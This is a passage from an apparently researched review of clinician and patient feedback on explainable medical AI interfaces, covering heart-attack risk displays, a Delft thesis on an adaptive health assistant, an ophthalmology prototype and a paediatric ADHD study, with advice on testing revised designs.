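1. A home screen lists the doctor's patients with their risk of a heart attack and highlights those at high risk.
2. A click on a patient brings up basic demographic details.
3. A second button produces a sentence that names the relevant diseases and when doctors diagnosed them, without codes.
4. Another button shows the relevant diagnoses as dots in order of time.
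5. The full history comes last, and a code appears only when the doctor points at a dot.

The redesign only partly addresses the complaints about too much and too little information. Adding the time between visits would help a clinician judge the patient but would not explain the prediction, because the model did not use it. The same is true of the demographic details, which a reader might wrongly assume had influenced the model. The redesign also left out the reliability of the prediction because the model could not supply it, a problem in the generation layer that a better screen can't fix.

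Plain language also made the explanation less precise. The explanation was originally a set of numerical rules about how recently a diagnosis had appeared, and the software rounded the cut-offs to put them into words. In one example, the rule required a score above 0.3125 for a past heart procedure, and the software described this as the procedure having appeared at least once in the last two visits. A patient with that record only at the second-to-last visit would score 0.25, so she would fit the description but not the rule.

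A Dutch project for patients arrived at a similar solution. *Designing Adaptive Explainable Interfaces for Agentic Health Assistants* (Kaars Sijpesteijn, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared three designs for an AI health assistant. In each, the user had a mild fever, a headache and a slight cough, and the assistant suggested a mild viral infection as the cause. The simplest design gave the conclusion and next steps in text. The middle one added an illustration, a temperature chart and a few measurements, such as heart rate. The most detailed one added bars showing the influence of each symptom, a medical timeline and a network diagram of the patient's data.

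Before recruiting anyone, Kaars Sijpesteijn showed early drafts to simulated users, created by giving Google's Gemini descriptions of people of different ages and abilities. Their feedback led to simpler screens and clearer icons. Simulated users can't replace real ones, but they can reveal problems such as an unlabelled icon with little effort. When real participants saw the detailed design, four of the 11 found its network diagram messy or unreadable on a phone, and three objected to irrelevant medical history. Either the simulated users had missed some problems or the design was too crowded to fix.

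The 11 participants, aged 23 to 79, rated the simplest design much clearer than the most detailed one (4.27 compared with 2.73 out of 5), but felt they understood the information about equally well in both (3.36 and 3.27). Eight would choose the middle design for real use, while six considered the most detailed one the most trustworthy. Participants may have seen a crowded screen as a sign of expertise, even if they didn't want to use it. Five said they trusted the assistant more when they could see the data behind its conclusion.

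Six of the 11 participants strongly preferred icons and images, but following their preference might have made the screen harder to understand for people with lower health literacy, who most need help. Adding icons and images lowered the clarity ratings of participants with lower health literacy by 0.95 points on average and raised those of the others by 0.29. In this small sample, the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the evidence is only tentative.

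The revised design has four levels of detail: the conclusion and next steps, a brief reason, the data that mattered, and the full records. Software scores the user's message from 1 to 5 for anxiety, uncertainty, curiosity and dispute, then multiplies each score by a weight. The highest result determines which level the user sees first.

| What the software looks for | Score | Weight | Result | Opening level if it wins |
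|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 2 | 0.35 | 0.70 | Conclusion and next steps |
| Uncertainty | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Brief reason |
| Curiosity | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Data that mattered |
| Dispute | 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Full records |

Anxiety has the highest weighted score, so the patient sees the shortest explanation first. With these weights, dispute can rank first only when its score is at least 4 and the other three scores, including anxiety, are at their minimum. In the thesis, anxiety takes priority because worried people need reassurance first, and the patient can still open the records or question the result at any level. But a patient who thinks the diagnosis is wrong has to look for the evidence herself. The weights came from interviews with experts, and Kaars Sijpesteijn does not present them as validated.

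### Markers without labels

A high usability score can hide specific problems. In *From Insights to Interface*, Arun, Dahlem and colleagues (2025) tested an early prototype with five ophthalmologists at a German clinic, who had between one and 22 years' experience. The prototype displayed eye scans with coloured overlays, possible diagnoses with confidence scores, and suggested text for the doctor's notes. The researchers simulated the AI's output because the prototype had no working diagnostic model.

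In sessions of about 45 minutes, the doctors thought aloud while completing a set of tasks and filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with scores from 0 to 100. They then compared alternative versions of five components and marked anything they disliked or didn't understand on printed screenshots.

The average usability score was 82.5, which is considered excellent. The doctor who gave the highest score, 90, asked where exactly the software was measuring fluid in the eye and wanted a legend for the overlay. Another doctor asked what the blue box was marking and whether it was always accurate. These are serious gaps in an explanation of a scan, but they hardly affected the scores because the questionnaire covers the system as a whole.

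Arun and colleagues ranked the problems by how serious they were, how many doctors had them and how much work a solution would take. Several doctors objected to suggestions that repeated what was already in their notes, so the next version was to show suggestions only when they were relevant. This saves reading time, but when the software shows nothing, the doctor can't tell whether it reached the same conclusion or missed the finding. A small mark for "no disagreement" would make the difference clear without repeating the text.

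In the comparisons, all five doctors preferred factual wording to suggestions phrased as questions, and four wanted suggestions below their notes rather than within them. These preferences are about convenience. Phrasing a doubtful suggestion as a question might make a doctor think harder about it, but the sessions weren't designed to test this.

Junior doctors valued the overlays for learning, while senior doctors wanted less repetition and tended to ignore suggestions that added nothing. One doctor wanted to be able to give a reason for rejecting a suggestion. The revised system records acceptances and rejections so that developers can retrain the models. Retraining could correct the models' errors, but it may also reproduce the doctors' mistakes if nobody checks the rejections against a confirmed diagnosis.

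### When everything on the list is important

Asking people to rate a list of information that an explanation could include is more systematic than waiting for comments, but the ratings may not help a designer choose what to include. In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) gave six Dutch paediatricians the case of Miriam, an invented seven-year-old with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers had used the literature to list 20 kinds of information that might explain a diagnosis. The paediatricians rated how important 18 of these were when explaining their own diagnosis to colleagues or to Miriam's mother, and how important all 20 were when receiving a diagnosis from an AI system.

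The paediatricians rated most of the list as important, and each item received the highest rating for the AI system from at least one of them. The team therefore designed displays for all 20 items and combined them into 12 interfaces. In open questions and a short discussion, the paediatricians added almost nothing to the list. It may have been complete, or its length may have left them with little energy for ideas of their own.

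In their ratings, all six participants wanted the system to show evidence against its diagnosis, although not all of them considered this important when explaining their own diagnosis to others. One of the resulting designs puts the total evidence for and against ADHD side by side, with the individual factors underneath. Showing the evidence against a diagnosis could make an explanation safer, since one-sided explanations made people in an experiment more likely to accept wrong answers.

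The team also revised its display of certainty before the paediatricians saw it. It had planned to show the probability that the diagnosis was correct, but realised that readers might take 50% for a random guess. Readers might also assume that a diagnosis below 50% must be less likely than some other one, which is false when there are several possibilities. The team replaced the percentage with five levels described in words and changed the underlying calculation.

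The same six paediatricians then rated the 12 designs, printed in a booklet. Every design had a median understandability rating of at least 4 out of 5. However, one paediatrician didn't understand the counterfactual display, and another didn't understand the table of the system's right and wrong answers. The group rated that table the best for judging the system's accuracy. A hospital that relied on the median might give every doctor the table without training them to use it, leaving some unable to do so.

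All six participants expected to need less explanation as they gained experience with the system. They thought its certainty and the evidence for and against a diagnosis would remain useful, while similar cases would matter less. A single session is too short to test that prediction, and an interface that suits new users may annoy them a year later.

### Who tested the revised versions

| Study | Who gave feedback | Test of the revised design | Outcome |
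|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and colleagues | Clinicians consulted during design, then 28 experts | New formats compared with word charts; none after the 20 comments | Rated interpretability |
| Panigutti and colleagues | 41 health workers | Ten team members compared the old and new interfaces | Judgements of usability |
| Schoonderwoerd and colleagues | Six paediatricians | The same six rated the 12 designs | Self-reported understanding, trust and usefulness |
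| Arun and colleagues | Five ophthalmologists | None reported | None |
| Kaars Sijpesteijn | 11 potential users | Expert review of the new framework | Experts' opinions |

None of these tests measured whether the revised explanation improved a diagnosis. Panigutti and colleagues came closest to testing the new interface against the old one, and their evaluators found the new one clearer and easier to use. But the evaluators belonged to the research team and had no medical background. One of them found the terms too technical, which the researchers reasonably attributed to the lack of medical training. For the same reason, the evaluators couldn't show whether removing the codes had helped nurses and doctors.

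Panigutti and colleagues could have repeated their original experiment with new participants and the new interface. But the model was right about every patient in that experiment, so they still could not have told whether the new explanations were clearer or only more persuasive.

### What comments can and cannot settle

A handful of participants is often enough to find common problems. If a problem affects a proportion *p* of users, and everyone affected mentions it, the chance of hearing about it from at least one of *n* participants is

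$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With five participants, a team has an 83% chance of hearing about a problem that affects 30% of users, but only a 41% chance if it affects 10%. With 11 participants, the second figure rises to 69%, and with 41 it is nearly 99%. In practice the chances are lower, because people don't mention everything that confuses them, and they won't report misreading a chart if they are sure they understood it.

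The people who comment may also differ from those who will use the system. All six paediatricians had a very positive attitude to AI support, and all five ophthalmologists already had some familiarity with AI. Doctors who distrust such software might raise more serious objections than a missing legend. In the heart attack study, which recruited health workers online, a common theme was the fear that AI would replace human judgement, and changing the dots or the codes would not address that fear.

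Comments often conflict, as they did over the amount of detail. Revealing information in stages is a compromise that lets each reader stop when she has had enough, but it may leave the evidence that would expose a wrong prediction two or three clicks away. A busy doctor who reads only the opening sentence has in effect received a short text rationale, which carries the same risks. Teams could record how often people open the deeper levels, particularly when the AI is wrong.

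The greatest danger is that a team keeps revising an interface until participants are satisfied. Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety even when they compare complete LLM answers, and a smooth narrative can satisfy them while hiding a false alarm. More trust is an improvement only when the assistant is right, but a designer might still aim for it because, in the Delft study, trust was the rating most closely associated with participants' intention to use the assistant.

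A suitable test for CHiRPE would randomly assign new clinicians to see the word chart, the single sentence, or the symptom chart with a narrative. The clinicians would classify each person themselves, and some of those people would be healthy but labelled high risk by the system. If clinicians accepted more of these false alarms when they saw the narrative, its rating of 4.32 would be a reason for concern.

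Smaller changes need less testing. To check that "narrowed coronary arteries" is clearer than code 414.01, a team could show each version to different nurses and ask what it means. A legend for the blue box needs a similar check, in which doctors look at a few scans and say what the box marks. When a revision adds new reasons or makes the text more persuasive, the team also needs to test it on cases the AI gets wrong.
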